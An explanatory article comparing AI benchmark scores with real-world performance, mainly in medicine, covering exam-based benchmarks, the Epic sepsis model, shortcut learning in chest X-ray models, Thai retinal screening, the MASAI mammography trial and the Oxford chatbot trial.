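# Testing AI Systems in Real Sectors Compared with General Benchmarks

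## What separates a benchmark from a test in use?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. A test in use is a study of a system with its real or realistic users, in the setting where they would normally rely on it, such as patients asking a chatbot about a headache or programmers working in their own company's code. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes much the same distinction in its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), where model testing confirms the capabilities a developer claims and field testing examines how people engage with AI in regular use.

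A system's benchmark score often differs from its measured performance in use. This difference, called the evaluation gap, occurs in many sectors, meaning fields of work with their own tasks, users, rules and outcomes. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases from education, healthcare, software engineering and law in which AI systems fell short in practice, many of them after strong test results. A collection of failures can't show how common the gap is, but it does show that the gap also occurs outside medicine.

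The gap raises three questions: what tests in use reveal that benchmarks miss, what developers and institutions should do with the findings, and how far findings from one sector apply to other sectors or to AI as a whole. Medicine has the fullest evidence, so a medical example is the best way to define the terms.

### How a benchmark works

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models, the programs behind chatbots. They describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon, which researchers then make a claim about. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is reasoning in several steps. The task is to answer primary-school word problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts the model's final answer as correct only if it equals the stored one. About 81% of the benchmarks in the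 review used exact match for at least part of their scoring, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

Medical benchmarks mostly take their questions from exams. MedQA, the most popular, uses questions from the US Medical Licensing Examination. Each item contains a short description of a patient, a question and a list of possible answers, and the score is the share of items the model gets right. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years and found that 60% assessed their models on public benchmarks made from exams.

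Once someone has written a benchmark's questions and answer key, a developer can test a new model on them without recruiting patients. Anyone can repeat the test, and scores are comparable between models that answered the same questions. Alaa and colleagues criticise current medical benchmarks but still expect benchmarks to remain the easiest way to evaluate new models, because measuring clinical usefulness usually means embedding a model in a health system, which most researchers can't do. NIST's January 2026 draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, recommends automated benchmarks on similar grounds for organisations short of time, expertise or money, but adds that they cannot meet every objective of an evaluation.

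Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 medical exam questions correctly, a score of 95%. The questions are a sample of all those the examiners could have set, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range. If researchers repeated the test many times with fresh questions of the same kind and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true score. That 95% is unrelated to the model's score of 95%. In this example, the interval runs from about 93.6% to 96.4%. With only 100 questions and the same score, it would run from about 91% to 99%, which is wider than most differences between leading models.

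How wide the interval should be depends on what the score is for. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly these questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The interval for generalised accuracy is wider because it has to allow for the choice of questions, and NIST found pairs of models that differed significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. Only 16% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Even a well-calculated interval applies only to questions like those in the test and does not show how a model would perform with patients.

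### From an exam score to a claim about patients

People who read that a model scored 95% on medical exam questions tend to conclude that it will answer real patients well, that patients will act on the answers, that their health will improve, and that the same will happen in other places. Each conclusion depends on an assumption that the exam did not test.

The claim that the model will answer real patients well assumes, first, that the exam measures clinical ability. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its users say it measures. Licensing exams have been refined over decades as tests of people. Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that they serve the same purpose for language models, and this seems right. A student who can name the treatment for meningitis has usually also spent time on wards learning to spot it, whereas a model may have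 learnt only to name the treatment.

A benchmark's question format can also mislead. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) argue that multiple-choice scores overestimate clinical ability because models can benefit from guessing strategies and biases in the answer options. They found little sign that the models had seen the questions during training, but still concluded that the standard scores were unreliable.

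Construct validity is something researchers can check. Alaa and colleagues did so for MedQA, using records from a large academic medical centre. For each exam question whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis, they retrieved ten doctors' notes in which the same drug or diagnosis appeared in the plan for the patient. GPT-4 answered 71% of the exam questions correctly and 28% of the matched real cases. Llama 3 did worse on the exam, at 54%, and better on the real cases, at 48%. The authors also calculated

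α = P(correct on the real case | correct on the exam question),

the chance that a model handles a real case correctly given that it got the matching exam question right. For a perfectly predictive exam α would be close to 1. For GPT-4 it was 0.29, hardly above its 28% on real cases in general, so a right answer in the exam was almost no guide to the matching patient. Some of this is probably down to the method. GPT-4 often gave no answer at all on the real notes, and matching cases by their correct answer is a crude way to find similar patients. Both models are also now several generations old.

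Newer models show a similar pattern, though on constructed tasks. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports results for ten models on Chinese-language material at three levels. The models scored between 0.975 and 0.997 out of 1 on knowledge of clinical guidelines, 0.292 to 0.658 on standardised patient scenarios, and 0.182 to 0.447 on scenarios built around real-world laboratory work. At that last level, they averaged 0.770 for identifying relevant clinical information, but only 0.165 for matching it to evidence and 0.160 for turning it into a recommendation. This is still a benchmark and, as the paper acknowledges, does not establish clinical effectiveness. But the results suggest that near-perfect recall of guidelines is a poor proxy for clinical reasoning.

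Even if the exam did measure clinical reasoning, real patients would ask different questions. This is distribution shift, a difference between the cases developers used to build or test a system and the cases it later handles. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, list two such differences for medical chatbots. Patients write their own questions and leave out necessary information that doctors include when they write the benchmark's questions. Patients also talk back and forth with the chatbot, while each benchmark question is a single message.

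The claim that patients will act on the answers concerns uptake, which is how far users notice, understand and act on the system's answers. Exams leave uptake out because they score only the model's answer, whereas real patients decide whether to follow it. If the invented model gave the right advice to 80% of real patients, and 60% of those followed it, only 48% would receive the right advice and act on it. A large randomised trial, in which patients did far worse than the chatbot they were consulting, suggests that uptake matters a lot. Raman and colleagues therefore sort a benchmark's hidden assumptions by what it takes to test them. Researchers can use samples of conversations to test assumptions about the questions and the conversation, and can build a better benchmark if those assumptions fail. Testing assumptions about what people do afterwards requires studies of people.

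To conclude that health will improve, one must also assume that good decisions lead to good health in this setting. Researchers seldom wait to see whether they do, and instead measure a proxy outcome, an easily measured substitute for the result people care about, such as a doctor's rating of the model's answer or the share of patients who choose the right clinic. A proxy can improve without health improving, because a patient may choose the right clinic but find no appointment there, or may have had an illness that would have cleared up anyway.

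The final claim concerns external validity, the degree to which a study's result holds for other people, places, times or systems. A good result from one teaching hospital may depend on its staff, its patients' language or the version of the model it used. The result may not even hold for everyone in that hospital. Mondal and Bhardwaj point out that a high average can hide a group of patients for whom the system fails badly.

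### Study designs, from weaker to stronger

Researchers have four main designs for testing claims like these. Their order below reflects how well they support a claim about use.

In a retrospective test, researchers run the system on old records and compare its output with what the clinicians found or did. Alaa and colleagues' matched cases are an example. Such a test is quick, uses real cases and puts no patient at risk. But the records contain only what somebody chose to write down, and nobody acts on the output. Researchers also often set aside a random portion of the records for testing and build the system on the rest, so the test records share the quirks of those used to build it.

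In a silent trial, the system runs on patients as they arrive, and researchers record its output without showing it to those making the decisions. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction that would need surgery. On a random fifth of the original data, it reached an AUROC of 0.90. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. In the silent trial, which ran from August to December 2020 and covered 523 kidneys, the AUROC was 0.50, and at its set threshold the model labelled every kidney as obstructed.

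The team first suspected differences between the patients, since the new infants were younger and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The team then found that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. After they saved the new images as JPEGs and reloaded them, the AUROC rose to about 0.85, and a retrained model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. Most of the drop therefore came from a non-medical distribution shift that no test on the original records could have exposed.

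Silent trials are common, but *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for conducting them. Clinicians can't see the AI's output during a silent trial, which makes the trial safe but also prevents it from measuring uptake.

A before-and-after comparison measures people's results with the system against their results before it arrived. Suppose a clinic sends 70% of its patients to the right department, introduces a model in January, and reaches 78% by April. The model may have caused the improvement, but so may a new head nurse or the end of the flu season. The clinic has no comparison group of people who worked without the system during the same months and went through the same changes. Mondal and Bhardwaj define a system's usefulness as a person's capability after using it minus a reference level. In their definition, the reference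 can be either the person's own level before using the system, which suits questions about lasting change, or what the person could do unaided at the same point in time, which suits questions about immediate help.

A randomised trial provides a comparison by assigning people, or whole groups such as clinics, by chance to work with or without the system. Chance spreads the experienced nurses and the difficult patients across both groups, so in a large enough trial a difference in results is probably due to the system. A larger trial also measures that difference more precisely. If 60 of 100 patients with the model choose the right level of care, and 52 of 100 without it, the difference is 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −6 to 22. The model might help a lot or do slight harm. With 1,000 patients in each group and the same percentages, the interval would run from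 about 4 to 12, which would be good evidence of a benefit.

Such trials are expensive, as *AI as an intervention* (2025) stresses, which is one reason to run the cheaper designs first. Randomisation also doesn't address every assumption behind the invented model's 95%. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes*, a 2026 literature review, summarises an earlier review by Lam and colleagues of 39 randomised trials of AI-assisted tools. About 77% of the trials had positive results. But 59% took place at a single centre, so their results may not hold at other sites, and only a third of the trials reported how patients responded to treatment.

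## Why did medical AI tools that passed their tests fail in hospitals?

Before chatbots, most hospital AI models were built for a single task, such as predicting one illness or reading one kind of image. Developers tested these models on old records or images, often with good results, and hospitals used some of them widely. Independent researchers later found that several did much worse in practice, for different reasons.

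### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About a third of patients who die in US hospitals have it, and early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use medical-records software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis about every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

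Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, meaning that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it about eight times out of ten. Researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, then tested the model on their own patients and published an AUROC of 0.63 in 2021, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

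The study covered 38,455 hospital stays. With the alert threshold at a score of 6, the counts were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed the other 67%. It still raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Even if staff answered only the first alert for each patient, they would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. That is a heavy workload, and staff who keep answering false alarms may start to ignore real ones. Clinicians had also given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 patients the model caught, so it could have brought treatment forward in at most 7% of sepsis cases.

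Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would reduce the alert burden, but the model would miss even more cases. The AUROC would not improve, because it already takes every possible threshold into account.

The model may have helped patients despite its poor accuracy. At one hospital, the death rate among high-scoring patients who had not yet received suitable antibiotics fell from 24.3% to 15.9% after the model was introduced, and the improvement remained after statistical adjustment. But this was a before-and-after comparison, so the model may not have been the cause.

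### Predicting what doctors already suspect

Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from how each defined a case of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic had counted every case billed as sepsis, although billing habits differ between hospitals and departments. Epic had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Michigan used a definition closer to the one US health authorities use, and excluded scores the model gave after a clinician had intervened. Singh objected that Epic had trained the model to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise and when, though he did not accuse Epic of a faulty analysis.

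Suppose a doctor sees a feverish patient at 10:00, suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood. At 10:15 the model recalculates the patient's risk, and the score jumps because patients with such orders often turn out to have sepsis. At 14:00 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. Measured against that time, the model's prediction came almost four hours early, but the doctor had suspected sepsis before the score rose.

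A second Michigan study, reported in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), looked for this effect in about 77,000 adult inpatients, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers used scores from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, when they used only scores from before a clinician ordered a blood culture.

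This is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model scores well by relying on something that accompanies the right answer in its data but is not what its users want it to detect. Shortcuts in medical records can be very informative. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models used only administrative data and the care team's activity. Without laboratory results, vital signs or doctors' notes, they came close to the published performance of models that used the full record.

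Ordinary checks don't catch a sepsis model that relies on doctors' existing suspicions. Researchers routinely look for leakage, which occurs when a model's test includes information that would not have been available at the time of the prediction, such as a diagnosis code entered at discharge. A blood culture order placed at 10:00 is available for a prediction at 10:15, so it passes this check. Testing the model at another hospital may not reveal the problem either, because doctors there also order cultures when they suspect sepsis.

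Yang and colleagues therefore want developers to establish, before a hospital uses a model, whether the information behind its performance exists when staff most need help, and whether the model has been shown to work without that information. To test this, researchers should choose a recorded sign that clinicians have begun to suspect a diagnosis, such as the first relevant test order, and score only the predictions made before it. They should then repeat the analysis with other plausible signs, since no record shows exactly when a doctor first became suspicious.

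The paper proposes this test but doesn't report a new experiment, and it acknowledges limits on what the test can prove. A nurse who is worried about a patient may take their temperature more often before anyone orders a medical test, and that can affect the model's prediction too. Leaving out later predictions also changes which patients remain in the analysis, so the drop from 62% to 53% in Michigan doesn't measure exactly how much the model depended on clinicians. It does show that the 87% figure was not a reliable measure of how well the model gave early warning. A model like this could still help sort patients after doctors have begun investigating. Hospitals would most want a warning on an understaffed ward where nobody has yet noticed that a patient is ill, but the model would be least useful there.

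### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Models that read images can take shortcuts too. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained and tested neural networks on 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A model trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

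Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the images from one training hospital, Mount Sinai, and 1.2% of those from the other, NIH. The researchers trained another network to identify the hospital from the X-ray alone, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sites. So a model could do well by identifying the hospital and giving every Mount Sinai patient a high pneumonia score.

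This shortcut greatly raises a model's AUROC, which is calculated by comparing pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. In the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai data, about 73% of these pairs match a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia against an NIH patient without it. A model that only recognises the hospital gets all of those right. Zech and colleagues ranked patients by hospital alone, ignoring the X-rays, and got an AUROC of 0.861. This method is useless within a single hospital, where every patient gets the same rank. The combined model's score fell from 0.931 on the pooled images to 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on NIH's.

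To test the explanation, the researchers built artificial groups of 20,000 patients, half from each training hospital, in which 5% of patients overall had pneumonia. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the model did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the training hospitals. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the model's score rose on images from the training hospitals but not on those from Indiana. This is good evidence of a shortcut, because the researchers produced the effect by changing only where the sick patients came from.

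The Indiana figure is less certain because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.745 to 0.885. Models trained at just one of the two hospitals did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at the hospital where they were trained, though they did worse at the other training hospital. A good result at one new site is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well at the next.

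The same fault reappeared when researchers rushed to build models for COVID-19. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) found that models were accurate on X-rays from the sources they had trained on but performed poorly on X-rays from new ones. The researchers attributed the difference to features a radiologist would disregard, such as the X-ray machine or the patient's position.

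### Eye screening in Thai clinics

A model can also interpret images accurately and still fail to help patients. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness if doctors don't find it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the photos away for review, and results could take up to ten weeks. Google Health's system detected signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes.

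Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that were using the system. They found that the clinics could not always produce images of the quality the system required. The developers had designed it to reject poor images rather than risk a wrong answer. But nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*.

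Accuracy figures can leave out the images a system rejects. Suppose a system receives one image from each of 100 patients, rejects 21, and reads the other 79 with 90% accuracy. Only about 71 of the 100 patients get a correct answer that day.

The clinics told patients with rejected images to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, which could mean time off work and a long journey. Nurses were frustrated when they could see no sign of disease in a rejected image, and some spent time retaking or editing it. Processing the images also required an internet connection, which was slow at several clinics. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours. But when the system worked, nurses could identify a positive case immediately and refer the patient sooner.

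Some of the harm was easy to fix without changing the model. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Beede (2020) describes how the team changed its procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images and the patient's records before anyone sent the patient to another clinic.

A larger study in Thailand supports the view that the main problem was outside the model. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) covers 7,651 patients whom nine primary care sites screened between December 2018 and March 2020. The system found 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the same images, and raised no more false alarms than they did. The study excluded people whose eyes the staff could not photograph at all, and it had no comparison group screened without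 the system. It is therefore good evidence that the system can read Thai patients' images, but not that using the system for screening saves more people's sight.

### A randomised trial in Swedish breast screening

AI has done better in breast screening, and the evidence is also much stronger. In Sweden's screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned women in the programme to this double reading or to reading with AI support. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software sorted mammograms by risk and supported the radiologists' decisions. One radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk mammograms, and two read the high-risk ones.

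The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results of a safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, which the researchers published before drawing wider conclusions. With AI, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They called back 2.2% of women for further tests with AI and 2.0% without it, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm. At that stage of the trial, AI support did not seem to make detection worse.

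Later results were better. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, a rise of 29%. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, and false alarms did not rise significantly.

Finding more cancers doesn't always help patients, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and finding them leads to needless treatment. The panel thought such cancers were unlikely to explain the result, because most of the extra cancers were invasive, though small and not yet in the lymph nodes. A more informative measure is the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Some of these are cancers that radiologists missed, so if AI support finds dangerous cancers earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers.

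In the latest results, the rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI. This drop was not statistically significant, but the researchers had designed the trial to test non-inferiority, that is, to check that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. The trial supports the claim that AI-assisted reading misses no more of these cancers than double reading, with far less work for radiologists, but it does not establish that AI-assisted reading misses fewer. Sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, a significant difference, while specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups.

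MASAI is stronger evidence than an accuracy study, partly because it was randomised. The radiologists also used the software to make real decisions, so the trial measured the combination of software, people and procedure that a clinic would adopt. The researchers followed the women long enough to count cancers that the screening had not found, whereas a test on old images can only show whether the software agrees with a diagnosis already on file. Non-randomised studies that the European panel cites found detection gains of 17% and 18%, which suggests that the benefit isn't limited to this trial.

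The MASAI trial tested only one way of using one product, and interval cancers are a proxy for deaths. The software has also changed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that MASAI used version 1.7 of a program called Transpara, and compares that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. The figure for interval cancers, which is harder to measure, did not improve. It was 45.0% for the older version and 44.5% for the newer one.

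### Sepsis prediction since the Michigan study

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients before they switch it on. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, using the scores it produced as patients came in. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the old version at every site.

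The new version also seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions. When the researchers moved the cut-off back to the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, which doctors use to assess sepsis, the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. However, the study could not count patients whose sepsis nobody ever recognised, because its definition of sepsis required both a culture and antibiotics.

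False alarms remain a problem, mostly because sepsis is uncommon. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, 1.8% of the encounters in the analysis involved sepsis. With a threshold that catches 60% of cases, the model would find about 11 of the 18 cases in 1,000 encounters. It would also wrongly flag 4% of the other 982, producing about 39 false alarms. Only about one flagged patient in five would have sepsis, even though MetroHealth had the best AUROC of the four.

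A nurse deciding whether to act on an alert needs to know whether the patient's latest score means sepsis is likely soon. Analyses by hospital stay typically measure instead whether the score crossed the threshold at any time before sepsis began. The median patient at Michigan received 93 scores, so there were many chances to cross it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* evaluated the new version both ways and found an AUROC of 0.86 by stay and 0.62 by individual score. By individual score, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one.

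Performance also varied so much between hospitals that one hospital's settings would not suit another. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set the threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. The Michigan study had to leave out 30% of sepsis cases because the patients met the criteria within an hour of arriving, before they had a blood count, and the model isn't reliable that early without one. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients, but note that health systems commonly install such tools without doing so. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

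A model is harder to test once hospitals rely on it. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the four health systems needed one for patient care, so they ran the new version live and the old one silently. Alerts from the new version may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that the study counted as signs of sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. The rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the switch, so this effect was probably small. The study did not examine whether fewer patients died.

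## Why do patients do worse than the chatbot they consult?

Hospital models like Epic's take their data from medical records. A chatbot relies on patients to describe their symptoms, and they then decide for themselves what to do with its answer. In June 2026, 25% of US adults said they used chatbots to work out what was causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor, according to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026).

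### The Oxford trial

University of Oxford researchers tested such consultations in a randomised trial published in February 2026 (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*). They asked 1,298 people in the UK to handle a medical scenario as though they had met it at home. The ten scenarios, which the team worked on with doctors, ranged from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain. In one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends (University of Oxford, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*).

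The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly Google, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Participants then said what condition might explain the symptoms and where they would seek help. A panel of doctors had decided the right course of action in advance.

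Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming the condition, as Rebecca Payne, a GP and co-author of the study, writes in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*.

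The gap for conditions is larger, at about 60 percentage points, but the course of action matters more for a patient's health. Someone with a bleed on the brain needs to call an ambulance, whether or not they can name the condition. For the course of action the gap was only about 12 points, and much of the problem was that the chatbots did badly even on their own. If every participant had entered the full scenario and followed the advice exactly, more than 40% of their decisions would still have been wrong. Danielle Bitterman, who studies patients' use of AI at the US hospital group Mass General Brigham, suggested to reporters that this is because models learn mostly from textbooks and case reports, and get little of the experience that teaches doctors to make such decisions.

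The trial's participants weren't ill, and Ethan Goh of Stanford University pointed out in The Star that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health than about an invented case. The gap could be smaller for real patients, because a person in pain can answer almost any follow-up question, whereas a participant knows only what the scenario contains. It could also be larger, because a frightened patient may describe symptoms less clearly than someone reading them off a page. The trial, which did not measure anyone's health, is good evidence that these three chatbots didn't help people make better decisions about written cases, but weaker evidence about how large the gap would be for real patients.

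### What went wrong in the conversations

The researchers inspected 30 of the conversations by hand, according to Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026). Participants often gave the chatbots incomplete or incorrect information, and the chatbots sometimes responded with misleading or incorrect information.

One participant told a chatbot about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, but left out details such as where the pain was and how often it came. The chatbot suggested indigestion. The scenario described gallstones, which the missing details would probably have pointed to. According to The Star, about half of the mistakes seemed to begin with the user in this way, though this is a rough estimate based on reading conversations by hand.

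Patients usually don't know which details matter, so it would be unfair to blame them for this. Doctors learn to ask for those details and depend heavily on the answers. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors read the referral letter, heard the patient's account, and reached a diagnosis that agreed with the final one in 66 cases. A benchmark question skips this stage because its writer has already picked out the relevant facts.

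Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two participants asked GPT-4o about the same scenario, a bad headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One called the headache terrible and received advice to rest in a dark room for a possible migraine or tension headache. The other wrote that it was the worst headache ever and had come on suddenly, and received advice to go to the emergency room for a possible brain haemorrhage or meningitis.

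The model was right to react to the second description, because a sudden and extremely severe headache is a recognised sign of bleeding on the brain. But a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can be signs of meningitis with or without such a headache. A doctor who heard the first description would also have asked how the headache began, whereas GPT-4o offered a reassuring explanation without asking.

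Even when a chatbot mentioned the right condition, users often left it out of their final answer. Payne writes that participants did not always notice or remember the diagnosis when they answered. *Bot-ched advice* (Blackburn, 2025) reports that some no longer considered it a real possibility by the end of the chat. The chatbots often mixed good suggestions with poor ones, which helps explain this. If a chatbot lists migraine, dehydration, a tension headache and meningitis, a researcher looking for a relevant condition can give the model credit for meningitis, but the patient has to work out which of the four to act on.

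### How much was lost at each step

These failures happen at different points in a consultation. Raman and colleagues reanalysed the Oxford data to estimate how much accuracy disappeared at each one. They began with the benchmark, in which the model receives a complete scenario from a doctor, and made the test more like real use one step at a time:

| What the researchers scored | Relevant condition named | Loss |
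|---|---|---|
| Model's answer to a doctor's full description | 95% | |
| Model's answer to a single message from a participant | 83% | 12 points |
| Model's performance over a full conversation | 64% | 19 points |
| Participant's final answer | 34% | 30 points |

Each step drops one assumption that the benchmark makes about use. In general, if R_B is a model's performance on the benchmark and R_D its performance in use, then

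R_D − R_B = Σ Γ_a,

where Γ_a is the change in performance that comes from dropping assumption a. In the Oxford case, 34 − 95 = −12 − 19 − 30 = −61.

Raman and colleagues call the first two of these "task assumptions", meaning assumptions about whether the benchmark's prompts and responses resemble those in real use. Together they account for 31 of the 61 points, and a better benchmark could avoid both.

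Raman and colleagues attribute the other 30 points to outcome assumptions, which concern what happens beyond the conversation, including uptake. No benchmark can test these assumptions, so they conclude that better benchmarks could close only about half of the gap. They recommend testing task assumptions first because those tests are cheaper.

The size of each loss depends on the order of the steps. Suppose the researchers had first given the model a doctor's complete description over several messages, and accuracy had fallen only from 95% to 90% because no facts were missing. Switching to participants' own messages would then have lowered it from 90% to 64%. The loss attributed to the conversation would have been 5 points instead of 19, and the loss attributed to the participants' wording would have been 26 instead of 12. The order matters because the two problems interact. A long conversation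 may lower accuracy only slightly when the information is good, but much more when it is poor.

Raman and colleagues note that the two task assumptions would still account for 31 points in total. That holds only if both come before the outcome assumptions. If the researchers had first shown people the model's answers to the doctors' descriptions, and 60% of the correct answers had led to a correct decision, the score would have fallen from 95% to 57%. That loss of 38 points would have left only 23 for the task assumptions. The roughly even split of the gap therefore depends partly on the order that Raman and colleagues chose. They describe the calculation as an illustration from one study that is useful for ranking assumptions, not as a precise measurement.

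The last 30 points need particular caution because they are a remainder. Raman and colleagues subtracted the 34% for final answers from the 64% for full conversations and attributed the difference to outcome assumptions. No experiment isolated the effect of people ignoring good advice. The remainder includes participants who missed the right suggestion, forgot it or didn't believe it, but it would also include any difference between how the researchers marked the model's answers and the participants' answers. It can't include the effect of those decisions on health, because the trial stopped at decisions.

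The figures set a rough upper limit on uptake. If the model and the participants were scored in the same way, participants named a relevant condition in at most 34 of every 64 conversations (53%) in which the model named one. Actual uptake is lower if some participants got the condition right without the chatbot's help, as many people in the control group did.

A German experiment comes closer to measuring uptake of advice directly. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 600 people without medical training symptom descriptions that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants judged whether the patient should go to the emergency room, see a doctor or stay at home. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom checker that asks a structured series of questions, and answered again.

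ChatGPT's advice made no difference to accuracy, which was 54.8% before it and 54.2% after. With Ada, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5%. Ada itself had solved 19 of the 27 cases (70%), so its users came fairly close to its accuracy.

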